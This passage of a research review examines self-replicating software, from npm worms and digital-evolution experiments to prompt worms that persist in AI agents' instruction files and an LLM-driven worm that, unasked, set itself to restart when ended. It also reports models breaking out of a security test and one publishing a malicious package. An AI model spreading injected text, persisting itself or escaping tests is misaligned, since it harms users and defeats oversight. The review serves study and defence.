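When a developer installs an infected package, the worm searches the computer for passwords and access keys and publishes what it finds on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If it finds a key that lets the developer publish on npm, it uses the key to release infected versions of other packages. Other developers install those, and the cycle repeats. The worm can spread without a flaw in npm's software because developers trust each other's packages, so no single patch can stop it. Someone has to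 withdraw each infected package and cancel each stolen key. NotPetya could also spread without a software flaw, by logging in to patched computers with real passwords.

A second wave in November 2025 reached almost 500 packages and, as CyberScoop reported, exposed more than 26,000 GitHub repositories (the folders in which programmers keep their projects) in less than a day. Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025) sets that number beside the roughly 180 packages affected in September, but the two figures count different things. Counted in packages, the second wave was two to three times as large as the first.

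The second wave came shortly before 9 December, when npm was due to cancel an old type of access key. Attacks continued after the cancellation, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded two more campaigns in April 2026. On 11 May attackers corrupted the automated system that TanStack, a group of projects, used to build its releases, so the projects' own release process published the worm. Akamai, another security company, reports that copies of the worm's source code appeared on GitHub the next day, which allowed other people to adapt it.

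Another attack that month published 639 infected versions in an hour before defenders stopped it. A later variant, ChainDrop, got into at least 868 packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. By then npm was holding every new package for 5 to 15 minutes while an automated scanner checked it. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* describes four packages that got past the scanner 111 days after the May attack, even though their payload was identical to the one used then.

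Defenders have halted individual waves quickly because npm is a central registry and can withdraw a package for everyone. They have not prevented new waves, because people keep launching and revising the worm. Published accounts describe the worm as following a fixed routine of searching, stealing and publishing. The attackers themselves changed the approach between December and May.

### Testing Carlsmith's claim about containment

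Carlsmith doubts that harm from AI systems that don't seek power would reach an existential scale, because people could notice, contain and correct it along the way. The history of computer worms is the best available record of programs that spread without seeking power, although worms are not AI systems.

Conficker is the clearest evidence for this, because it spread first with people directing it and then without them. While its creators were active, they responded to a patch by adding new ways to spread, and they responded to the blocking of 250 addresses by switching to 50,000. After defenders cut them off, the worm never changed again. It kept spreading until about the end of 2010, then declined steadily. Its copies did resist in a sense, by interfering with antivirus programs and blocking security websites, but its creators had written those defences in advance. None of the worms described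 here found a new way to protect itself. Defenders could therefore take apart a captured copy and rely on every other copy of that version behaving the same way, which they could not do with a worm that changed its approach.

Worms give less support to the claim that harm is limited by the power a system already has. NotPetya collected administrators' passwords and spread to countries its makers apparently meant to spare. Shai-Hulud gains permission to publish packages that its makers previously had no access to. Each worm can do more as it spreads, though neither worm's code includes any concept of power. This growth is limited, because a worm cannot invent new ways into computers that its existing methods can't reach. But the limit may be high, and the makers may not know what it is.

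Conficker, PlugX and Mozi all kept circulating for years after their operators had gone, mostly because the owners of infected machines didn't know or didn't care. Carlsmith's argument depends on people acting once they have noticed a problem, and with these worms many did not. A defender of the argument can answer that the stakes were low. Internet providers had little reason to spend money removing a worm that nobody controlled, and they would presumably have done more if it had been destroying hospitals' records.

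That answer seems right for slow worms, where a stronger motive would have led people to clean more machines, but it doesn't help with fast ones. Slammer's victims had strong reasons to stop it, yet it reached nearly all of them in about ten minutes, before anyone could have organised a response. A program that spreads this quickly doesn't have to resist people's efforts to stop it. Carlsmith's reassurance holds against such a program only if people can repair the damage afterwards.

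## Can copying alone make a program more dangerous over time?

After defenders cut Conficker's creators off from the worm, its copies stopped changing. A worm whose copies kept changing without an author might have become harder to remove each year. But the older fear of self-copying technology is that large numbers of copies are dangerous even if they never change.

### Replication as the hazard

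Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, gave a well-known version of this view in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), which compared robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines with the weapons of the twentieth century. He wrote that one bot can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and protected information. Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough to build a replicator, so a small group or a laboratory accident could start a catastrophe. His example is grey goo, which Carlsmith also mentions and which involves no planning. He quotes the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who had imagined artificial "bacteria" that could reduce the living world to dust in days.

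Joy did not extend the fear to computer worms. He wrote that replication in a network can at worst disable a machine or take down a network or a service. He thought the greater danger began with replicators that act on the physical world. Since then, NotPetya has disrupted shipping and WannaCry has led hospitals to cancel appointments, so taking down a network can do more physical harm than his remark suggests.

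Drexler later argued against the fear he had helped to start. He and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". According to Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, the paper's message was that systems that don't copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things from molecules. A tiny factory doesn't need to move about, feed on natural resources or mutate. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody could build a dangerous replicator, but only with great difficulty and for little reward. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, had answered Joy differently. He thought the technologies were inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and oversight to giving up the research.

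Drexler and Phoenix's reply works for factories but not for worms. A nanomachine would have to find raw materials and build a working copy out of them, whereas a worm arrives on a computer that already has everything needed to store and run it. Slammer fit in a single packet. Worm authors also have a reason to make their programs copy themselves, since copying lets them reach computers they could not attack one by one. A fixed-logic worm is limited by the number of computers vulnerable to it. Joy's argument therefore shows that copying multiplies the harm a worm does, up to that limit, but gives no reason to expect the limit to rise.

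### Adaptation without foresight

Copying can raise the limit on how dangerous a program becomes if the copies change. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants spread faster than others. The faster variants then become more common and further changes build on them, without any individual having to predict anything.

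Suppose a program has a million copies, and each generation replaces the last without changing the total. One copy has a change that lets it leave 10% more descendants than the others. The ratio of changed to unchanged copies then grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation. After 50 generations there are about 117 changed copies, too few for anyone to notice. After 100 there are about 13,600, after 150 about 618,000, and after 200 about 995,000.

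This calculation leaves out luck. If the number of descendants varies at random around its average, a lone copy with a 10% advantage has only about an 18% chance of founding a lasting line, because its line may die out in the first few generations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) also finds that natural selection can be extremely slow while the better-adapted line is still rare.

Selection can also produce something that looks like resistance. Suppose defenders filter out every copy of a worm whose code they recognise, and one copy in a thousand differs enough to get through. If the survivor's descendants double ten times, there are about as many copies as before, and the filter recognises none of them. No copy has noticed the filter or tried to avoid it. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way. This weakens Carlsmith's reassurance that systems which don't seek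 power won't act to keep it when people try to stop them, because a population can survive efforts to remove it even if none of its members tries to survive.

### Do worms meet the conditions?

The idea that malicious programs might evolve dates back to at least 1983, when Fred Cohen's definition of a computer virus allowed for a "possibly evolved" copy. He was mainly interested in how far an infection could travel. Cohen (1987) showed that a virus can spread from one user to another through an intermediary, even if the two never share information directly. His experiments suggested that systems with high security were vulnerable too.

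Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, concluded that computer viruses do not really evolve. Thousands existed by then, some in a dozen or more variants, but programmers had created the variants by altering the code to avoid detection or do a different kind of damage. Polymorphic viruses did change their own code from copy to copy, but they followed a fixed procedure that left their function the same. Spafford knew of one partial exception, in which two strains of a Macintosh virus sometimes combined into an infection unlike either parent, but the offspring usually could not reproduce.

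He thought someone could in principle write a virus that evolved. He expected it to be many orders of magnitude larger than most of the programs it infected, and doubted that enough computers could run it.

Worms copy themselves almost perfectly. Networks check data for transmission errors and discard damaged packets, and a random change that did get through would usually break the program. Some worms spread faster than others, so selection does act on the versions that people write, but worms have no source of new versions other than people.

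Selection would also have very little time to act on a fast worm. Suppose Slammer had started from two computers, one with the ordinary worm and one with a variant that spread 10% faster. By the growth equation, the variant would have had about 2.7 times as many copies as the original by the time the two had infected 75,000 computers. Growth would then have stopped, so the variant's share would have stopped rising too.

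Mozi has had far more time. If a variant that caused 10% more new infections had appeared and survived its early generations, it could have grown from one device to half of the infected devices in about 100 generations, or six weeks at ten hours per generation. But Mohammed and colleagues found no new version in ten months. Natural selection produced no change because the copies did not vary.

### Replicators in closed worlds

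Researchers have supplied the missing variation in simulations. The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. He started it with a replicator he had written and introduced random copying errors. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes the appearance of new kinds of program that exploited the others. His original program was 80 instructions long. A parasite of 45 instructions had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead, so it took less time to copy. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that some of Tierra's programs came to depend on each other. A later system, Avida, gave extra running time to programs that performed calculations.

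In Tierra and Avida, selection improved a replicator that someone had already built. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random 64-byte strings and treated each as a program in a very simple language. In each round they joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could overwrite itself, and split it in two again. Nothing in the system scored the programs or rewarded copying. Within 16,000 rounds, self-copying programs had taken over the soup in 40% of runs.

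The replicators kept changing after that. In one version of the experiment, all the code sat on a single long tape, and the computer started running it from random points. These replicators tended to have a long stretch that did nothing, followed by a short part that did the copying. The researchers think the idle stretch helps because a program that starts halfway through its working part usually fails, and padding makes such a start less likely. Random changes and differences in how well programs copied themselves were enough to produce the padding, without anyone designing it.

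The 2024 paper concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other, not through random initialization or mutation. Two of the same researchers revised this conclusion with new colleagues in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). Their detector could recognise a single replicator, whereas the earlier work could only detect one after it had taken over. The interacting soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average, compared with about 29 million when strings were drawn entirely at random. But when the researchers made about half of the bytes valid instructions, random drawing found a replicator after only 450,000 programs, about ten times sooner than the soup did. Interaction was still necessary for a replicator to spread. In further tests, limiting how far programs could build on earlier copied pieces prevented replicators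 from taking over but not from appearing.

These results show that replication can begin with no designer and no plan, but only in favourable conditions. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, and saw no replicators after billions of executions. The shortest replicator they could write by hand in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, and even a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator produced none by chance. Slammer, an unusually short worm, was 376 bytes long and had to exploit a specific flaw in one product. The chance that a worm will assemble itself from random data on the Internet is negligible.

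The replicators could not leave their simulations either. Ray's programs ran only on his simulated machine, and on a real computer they were just data. The programs in the soups had no input or output, and could read and overwrite only one another. As the replicators multiplied and got better at copying themselves, they gained no more computers and no new abilities outside the simulation.

### Hendrycks's argument about AI

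In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that selection will act on AI systems in the open economy because they will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Systems will vary because companies and armies will want different ones. Later systems will resemble earlier ones because developers will base new systems on old ones or imitate successful ones. Customers will adopt some systems more than others. He points out that selection doesn't require exact copying and gives the example of web browsers, which changed over a few decades as users abandoned some and rivals imitated the most successful.

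He then argues that selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system has any intentions. One company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, and another might tell its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. A system that only appears useful may spread just as well as one that is useful. He concludes that even if some developers build considerate systems, less considerate ones will tend to displace them.

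Selection offers another route to the behaviour that worries Carlsmith. In Carlsmith's account, a system works out that power would serve its objectives. In Hendrycks's, a habit of gaining power or avoiding shutdown could spread because systems that have it leave more successors, even if none of them has worked out that it is useful. But the systems Hendrycks describes do plan. He lists planning ability among the traits that will vary, and in his scenario they manipulate people and embed themselves in power grids to avoid deactivation. His paper supports the view that selection could produce dangerous planners, but not the view that non-planners would be equally dangerous.

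The three conditions are also easy to meet, which strengthens the first half of his argument but weakens the second. Browsers meet them, yet they did not become selfish in any troubling sense. Selection favours whatever gets a system copied, which for AI has so far been mostly people's choices.

### Who controls the copying

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their objection on this point. In *The Selfish Machine* they compare AI development to domestication. They argue that developers can select for obedience and against aggression, much as farmers bred animals for docility, so even ruthless competition between companies need not favour selfish systems. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could pose a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

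The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which announced their April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which no one does. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports their argument that any imperfect control over reproduction will favour the variants that escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. They propose controls on replication itself, and changes to selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*.

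Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that their examples of evolution at the frontier of AI belong to the breeder kind. Developers do improve prompts and whole models by generating variants and keeping the best, but people set the tests and decide what to copy at each stage. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) similarly assumes that people will at first decide which systems receive computing power, but the antibiotic argument is about what happens when that control has gaps. That argument is sound only if a system can reproduce through a gap and vary in ways that future copies inherit. Neither side has shown how often that will happen.

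A comment on Boudry's website cites worms and viruses in support of his view, calling them a decades-long natural experiment in which self-propagating software has constantly mutated without coming close to taking over the Internet. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because programmers made nearly all of the changes. It shows that defenders can keep pace with human authors, but it provides little evidence about programs that produce their own useful variations, which worms have hardly ever done.

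AI systems may not have to rely on random variation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* compares natural selection with two faster mechanisms. In one, copies inherit what their predecessors learned. In the other, called agent-directed evolution, the system generates and selects its own variants, so it partly decides how it will improve. When learning is effective enough, adding each mechanism speeds up adaptation. But a system that chooses among possible changes by estimating their results is planning in Carlsmith's sense. Blind selection can replace planning if there are many generations and the copies vary, but a replicator that adapted fast enough to stay ahead of its defenders would more likely be one that planned its own changes.

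## Can a message that plans nothing spread through AI systems?

A conventional worm is a program whose instructions a computer follows exactly. A prompt worm is text that gets AI applications to reproduce it and pass it on to other AI applications. It does nothing until a language model reads it, and it spreads only if the model roughly follows its instructions.

Prompt worms exploit the fact that language models can't reliably tell instructions from material they are only supposed to work on. An application gives its model the developer's instructions, the user's request and any emails or web pages it has fetched as one stream of text. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in an email, and the model may follow them. Security researchers have called this prompt injection since 2022. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks of this kind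 have grown into a form of malware. They write that vendors' updates make particular attack texts less effective but don't remove the weakness. No patch stops all such attacks the way one patch protected a computer against every copy of Slammer.

A text can spread through this weakness if applications take in outside text automatically, their models copy it into what they write, and other such applications read the result.

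### The experiments of 2024

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built an email assistant and a prompt worm to attack it, which they called Morris II. The assistant stored incoming messages in a database. To draft an email, it fetched the most relevant stored messages and gave them to a language model as background. An attacker's message could sit in the database until a later request retrieved it. If the model followed the instructions in the message, it copied the message into the new email and added private details from other stored messages. The recipient's assistant then stored that email and could spread the worm in the same way. The attacker had to send only one message and didn't need to know which model the assistant used.

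The tests used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. About one in five emails the model generated compromised a new assistant. An infected assistant would therefore cause more than one new infection, on average, once it had written more than five emails to people with uninfected assistants of the same kind. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports a test in which the text passed through 20 assistants in a row. It kept copying itself and carrying out its payload nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. If 64% is the share that survived all 20 steps, each step succeeded about 98% of the time.

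Nobody had to open an attachment or click a link, but in some tests a user had to send the draft the assistant had written. The private details went to other people in the chain, not back to the attacker. Cohen and his co-authors attacked only their own software because they did not want to release a worm.

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied spread through much larger populations. They simulated agents, programs that use an AI model to choose actions as well as produce text. Each agent ran on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images, and kept an album of images it had recently seen. In every round the agents paired off at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked the other a question about it, and the image then went into the other agent's album. The researchers altered one image, too slightly for a person to notice, so that agents would choose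 it and produce harmful text.

Let c be the share of agents that carry the image. A carrier that asks a question passes the image on with probability β, and any carrier loses it with probability γ per round, mainly because newer images push it out of the album. Only half of the agents ask questions in a given round, so

dc/dt = β·c·(1 − c) ÷ 2 − γ·c.

The same equation describes a worm that can reinfect computers after their owners clean them, with β ÷ 2 as the rate of spread. The reproduction number is β ÷ 2γ. The image dies out if β is at most 2γ, and otherwise the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ ÷ β. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, each carrier passes the image to four others at the start, and three-quarters of the agents end up carrying it.

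In a population of 256, the image spread from one agent to nearly all the others within 24 rounds. In a population of one million it took 27 to 31 rounds, but Gu and colleagues started that run with 1,024 agents already carrying the image to save computing power. By their formula, starting from one agent would have added about 14 rounds, even if the image spread at every opportunity and no agent ever lost it.

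The simulation favoured the attacker, because the researchers tuned the image on the models that the agents were running and let any agent meet any other. Malicious text used in place of the tuned image infected no agents. The researchers offered the condition β ≤ 2γ as a target for defenders but had no practical way to meet it. Cutting the album to two images slowed the spread but didn't stop it.

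Both 2024 studies tested models that developers have since replaced several times, in systems the researchers had built themselves. Both attacks also had a weak hold on each victim. Morris II depended on the assistant fetching the infected email, and the image in *Agent Smith* disappeared once enough newer ones arrived.

### Text that an agent stores as its own instructions

The 2026 experiments used software that people had already deployed, and the texts they tested lasted much longer. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. More than 40,000 copies were active in April 2026. OpenClaw can run commands, edit files and send messages on more than 50 platforms. Whenever it starts, it loads a file of standing instructions, which it can also edit.

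The AgentWorm text gets an agent to add it to that file. The agent then reads the text as one of its own instructions every time it starts, carries out the payload and passes the text to other agents in shared chats. The researchers tested three ways of passing it on: a link to a web page, an add-on package from the platform's marketplace, and the text itself. With three payloads and five models, they ran 50 trials for each combination of route, payload and model, 2,250 in all. A trial succeeded only if the text got into the file, the payload ran after a restart and the agent then passed the text on.

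The attack succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. The add-on package was the most effective route, at 82%. In a separate test of 90 infected agents, every file still contained the text after five restarts. The researchers also let the text pass along chains of up to five agents. Chains averaged 4.8 steps with the add-on and 4.1 with the link, but only 3.0 when each agent had to write out the text for the next one, because the wording became vaguer and less commanding along the way. So prompt worms have copying errors that conventional worms lack, although in these tests the errors only weakened the text.

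The agents ran on a single machine and talked through a simulated chat channel. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, because in a real chat other messages would compete for the agent's attention and people might notice a request to change its instructions.

In a projection for 40,000 agents, each one met five others per cycle of interaction. The reproduction number before any cleaning would be 5 × 0.84, or 4.2, with the most compliant model and 5 × 0.40, or 2.0, with the most resistant. If operators cleaned 5% of infected agents per cycle, at least 95% of agents would be infected at any time. If they cleaned half, the share would be 37% to 58%. The five contacts are an assumption, because nobody has measured how many others an agent meets. With one contact per cycle and half of the infected agents cleaned, the worm dies out.

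The projection also understates spread in one way. It counts only trials in which the payload ran, but an agent that blocks the payload can still pass on the text. With Kimi-K2.5, the text reached the next stage in 55% of trials, not the 40% used in the projection. The projection is therefore a hypothetical calculation, not a forecast.

### Worms that cross between frameworks

Two months after *AgentWorm*, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) tested three agent frameworks, the software people use to build and run agents. Zha and Wang withheld the frameworks' names while the makers worked on fixes. They wrote a program to search each framework's source code for files that an agent can write and that the framework later feeds back to its model. It found 31 such files across the three frameworks.

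The most useful of these files to an attacker were the ones that agents check on a timer for work to do. Once such a file contains the text, the agent reads it at the next check and posts it to a shared chat, without further action by the attacker or a user. The text passed through three agents in a row within each framework, and did the same across frameworks, without adaptation, when the agents shared a chat. Zha and Wang also tuned their texts so that the meaning would survive when a model summarised them, which addresses the fading that Zhang and colleagues had seen. They report that this helped but give no figures.

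They conclude that the weakness lies mainly in how agents are built rather than in particular models, since the attack worked every time with both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The evidence is weak because both models are old and the paper doesn't report the number of trials. Zhang and colleagues tested five models and found that the most compliant was twice as vulnerable as the most resistant. The two results are consistent if the framework determines whether a text can persist and the model determines how often the text gets in.

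### How well the defences worked

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi proposed a detector that compares a model's input with its output, since a text that copies itself makes the two resemble each other. In their tests, it caught every worm message and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. It also worked on new attack texts. But a text that survives as a paraphrase, like those Zha and Wang tuned, would resemble its source less and presumably be harder to catch.

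Zhang and colleagues first tried defending OpenClaw with written rules like those its users share online. General advice to be careful cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 55% on the four models in this test. The strictest rules, which told the agent never to change its own files at another's request, cut it to 37%. These rules are weak because the model reads them alongside the attacker's text, often from the same file, and gives both the same authority.

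Restricting the commands that an agent could run stopped the payload in every trial. But 70% of agents still passed the text on, and they could start doing harm if their owners later relaxed the restriction. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that discards changes to its files, reduced all three stages to zero. The researchers found that none of 82 published OpenClaw configuration files used this setting, but most of the files were templates and backups, so they are an imperfect guide to what working agents use.

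Zha and Wang found the same trade-off in ordinary permissions. In one framework, disabling messages kept the text from spreading but not from persisting, and disabling file changes did the reverse. Stopping both required removing most of what made the agent useful. They designed a defence that tracks which files untrusted text has touched and stops an agent from reading those files back into its model while the agent can still take risky actions. After the agent reads outside content, the defence also removes its ability to take those actions until a separate check or a person restores it.

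This defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated in the framework where they tested it. They also prove that it stops all attacks of this type if the software intercepts every relevant read and action. It is harder to judge how much the defence would interfere with normal use. Sending a message to another agent or an outside system counts as risky, so an email assistant that had just read a message might need approval before it could reply.

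### Has a prompt worm spread outside the laboratory?

Matsuoka reviewed public reports up to 5 August 2026 and found none that describes a prompt worm spreading among real users. He classes Morris II and AgentWorm as laboratory results. The closest real cases he found were malicious add-ons for agents. One study of 98,380 public add-ons confirmed 157 that stole data or hijacked agents, but found no outbreak that spread by itself.

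He also excludes two incidents from July 2026. In one, OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were pursuing the test's goal, and no self-copying text was involved. In the other, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. The package reached them through a public registry and did not spread from one computer to another.

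Matsuoka relied on public reports and was looking for a more elaborate kind of attack, in which hidden instructions lie dormant until a signal activates them, so he could have missed a small or unnoticed prompt worm. Brodt and colleagues list 36 attacks from 2023 to January 2026 and classify three as AI worms, but their table mixes research demonstrations with real incidents, so it doesn't establish whether a prompt worm has spread outside research either.

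### Is the message planning, or the host?

The text of a prompt worm fails Carlsmith's test for planning even more clearly than WannaCry does. The text has no model of outcomes and no procedure for choosing among actions, and it does not run on its own. Its author chose the wording based on expectations about how models will react, much as Morris's expectations shaped his one-in-seven rule.

The hosts are harder to classify, because a language model might plan. Morris II needed little planning from its host. The assistant wrote the email its user wanted and copied the text into it, and the user's choice of recipient determined where the text went next. In *Agent Smith*, the agents wrote a short plan before choosing an image. Even if that was planning, it made no difference to the spread, because the image was tuned so that an agent would choose it whatever the plan was.

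AgentWorm relied more on its hosts. When a victim hesitated, the infected agent wrote a follow-up that addressed the objection, and if the conversation failed, it started another, up to three in all. Repeated attempts raised the success rate from 54% to 78% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 22% to 40% with Kimi-K2.5. Chance is enough to explain these gains, though the agents may also have planned how to persuade their victims. Three independent attempts with a 54% chance of success each would succeed at least once in about 90% of cases, and three at 22% would do so in about 53%. The actual rates were lower, so there is no evidence in these figures that later attempts were more persuasive than the first.

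Brodt and colleagues distinguish attacks whose steps the attacker fixes in advance from attacks whose text has the host's model find out what it can reach and work out the next step. They place only one of the 36 attacks in their table in the second group, and that one did not copy itself. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) contrasts the "encoded logic" of traditional worms with the "generated logic" of a worm that runs its own language model. Prompt worms don't fit neatly into either category, because their text is fixed and the host's model does any reasoning.

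One could reply that the planning criterion should apply to the whole system of text, models, stored files and chat channels, not to the text alone. If some of the models plan, then the system includes planning and prompt worms are no counterexample to the criterion. This reply has some force for AgentWorm, where an infected agent takes on the aim of getting its neighbour to adopt the text. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well, and that might be true of an infected agent during a single conversation.

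A message can spread through AI systems without anything planning the spread as a whole. Zhang and colleagues could project the spread from contacts, success rates and cleaning rates, without assuming that anything wanted the text to spread. No host in the experiments is reported to have sought out the best-connected agents or prepared for a clean-up. Similarly, the people who pass on a chain letter can make plans of their own, but none of them has to plan its route. The 2024 worms are the clearest evidence that text can spread without planning, because they only needed their hosts to copy them. The evidence on AgentWorm doesn't settle whether its hosts planned their conversations, but it gives no reason to think that anyone except the worm's author planned anything beyond those conversations.

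### What this implies for testing a model

If the text is what replicates, testing a model for planning or power-seeking will not show how readily it would spread the text. A model with no harmful aims can still copy a harmful text. Evaluators would have to measure how often the model adopts such a text and passes it on, as Zhang and colleagues did.

A model's measured tendency to spread a worm doesn't carry over from one system to another. MiniMax-M2.5 adopted and spread the add-on version of AgentWorm in 91% of trials on OpenClaw, but in 57% on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework for which the researchers had adapted the attack. With OpenClaw's sandbox switched on, the rate was zero. Matsuoka therefore argues that security analysts should assess the model together with its tools, permissions and stored files. A clean model that is only modestly susceptible can do substantial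 harm if it has too many permissions.

Testing each kind of agent separately can also miss a worm that needs a mixture of them. Suppose an infected agent of either kind infects, on average, 0.6 agents of its own kind and 0.5 of the other. If the two kinds never communicated, the text would die out in both. When they do communicate, each infected agent causes an average of 1.1 new infections, and the text spreads. Matsuoka gives a similar example with invented rates, where the combined reproduction number is 1.092. In that example, isolating agents from outside messages and removing stored copies of the text lowers the number to 0.381.

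## What changes when the worm itself can plan?

A prompt worm depends on whatever model reads it, while an LLM-driven worm runs its own model on computers it has taken over and uses it to work out how to attack others. In June 2026 Jonas Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, described such a worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The worm's model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own hardware. The researchers don't name the model, but it dates from 2025 and fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models.

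### What the Toronto worm did

The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations, and devices such as cameras and printers. They planted at least one weakness in each machine. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm from one additional machine and left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm found 31.3 of the planted weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines, and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. The copies made further copies for about five generations on average, and two runs reached a seventh generation.

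Guan and colleagues report that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure appears to be 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of machines whose weakness the worm had found. A set-up mistake also made one machine impossible to take over in ten of the runs, and leaving it out of those runs raises the 70% to about 71%.

The counts of controlled machines and of copies are fairly reliable, because the researchers inspected every machine directly instead of relying on the worm's own logs, which a copy could have altered. The count of weaknesses found is less reliable, because a second language model judged whether the worm's notes described the right flaw. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed when it came out, according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. The researchers are withholding the worm's code, so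 for now outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

### Failed attempts and second tries

Most of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine failed. It identified the right flaw in 82% of attempts. The paper gives the success rate for taking control as 44% of all attempts, but its machine-by-machine list adds up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. The 44% probably counts only the attempts that had already found the flaw, since 44% of 82% is 36%, which is close to the 34% from the list. Once the worm controlled a machine, it installed a working copy 88% of the time.

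When the worm identified a machine's flaw but still failed to take the machine over, two-thirds of the time the model's attack code didn't work. In another quarter of these failures, the worm had identified the kind of flaw but not its location. Guan and colleagues conclude that the model had less trouble choosing an attack than writing it without mistakes. One of the 33 machines had the flaw that WannaCry exploited, and the worm took it over in only 8 of 30 attempts. WannaCry came with finished code for this flaw, but it could have infected only that one machine.

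The worm made up for failed attacks by retrying. Each run contained about 66 attempts, or two per machine, and a later copy could attack a machine that had resisted an earlier one. If every attempt had a one-in-three chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 56% after two attempts and 70% after three. But some machines were much harder to compromise than others. One was compromised in all 15 attempts, while two others were compromised only twice in 103 combined attempts. Retrying helped with machines of moderate difficulty but did little against the hardest.

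Part of this recovery came from fixed rules. The researchers had found that the model on its own kept repeating approaches that had already failed. They therefore added an ordinary program that counts failures, has the model come up with a new approach after a set number of them, and abandons a machine after a set number of steps. The counter works like the one in the worm that Staniford and colleagues simulated in 2002.

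### Is this planning in Carlsmith's sense?

For each machine, the model wrote a plan of attack from what it had learned so far. A second call to the model compared the plan with the record of earlier attempts and removed whatever had already failed. A third call chose the next action, and later calls summarised the result and judged whether the attack was making progress. The Toronto worm therefore met Carlsmith's requirement that a system use its plan in choosing what to do, while NotPetya had nothing comparable.

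The model planned for only one machine at a time. Copies of the worm followed fixed procedures to reserve targets, so that two of them didn't attack the same machine, and to share the passwords they found. The published design has no step at which the model plans how the worm as a whole should spread, although the researchers left out parts of the design. The researchers set the objective, which was to take over as many machines as possible. The test didn't require strategic awareness, because the network contained no people whose reactions the model could have predicted.

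In two cases a copy set its program to restart if someone ended it, which comes closer to what worries Carlsmith. Nobody had asked for this, and Guan and colleagues think the model inferred it from the general goal of keeping a copy running. Conficker also protected itself, but its creators had written those defences. Two cases are thin evidence that the model reasoned about survival. Administrators routinely set programs to restart automatically, so the model may have followed a practice common in its training text.

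It is also hard to say how much of the worm's success came from planning, because the paper reports no run in which a fixed-logic worm with a large collection of exploits attacked the same network. Such a worm would have taken over some of the machines, perhaps many. The closest comparison is between the Toronto worm with and without a standard kit of ready-made attacks. It did about as well either way, so it was not just choosing from a list that other people had written.

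### What a patch still achieves

One patch was enough to protect a computer against WannaCry, but on the Toronto network a single patch would have protected at most one of the 33 machines. Fifteen machines each had a different software flaw from the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The other 18 had only weak settings, guessable or reused passwords, or faults in programs written for that one company, and no vendor issues patches for those. Installing every available patch would have protected at most 15 machines.

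The researchers chose this variety. In a real company, hundreds of computers may run the same unpatched program. A patch would protect all of them against one way in, but the worm would look for another. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, said in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that defenders now have to anticipate every weakness a device might have. He also expects attacks on computers that human attackers would never have bothered with, such as one in a corner coffee shop, because the worm can use them to reach better targets.

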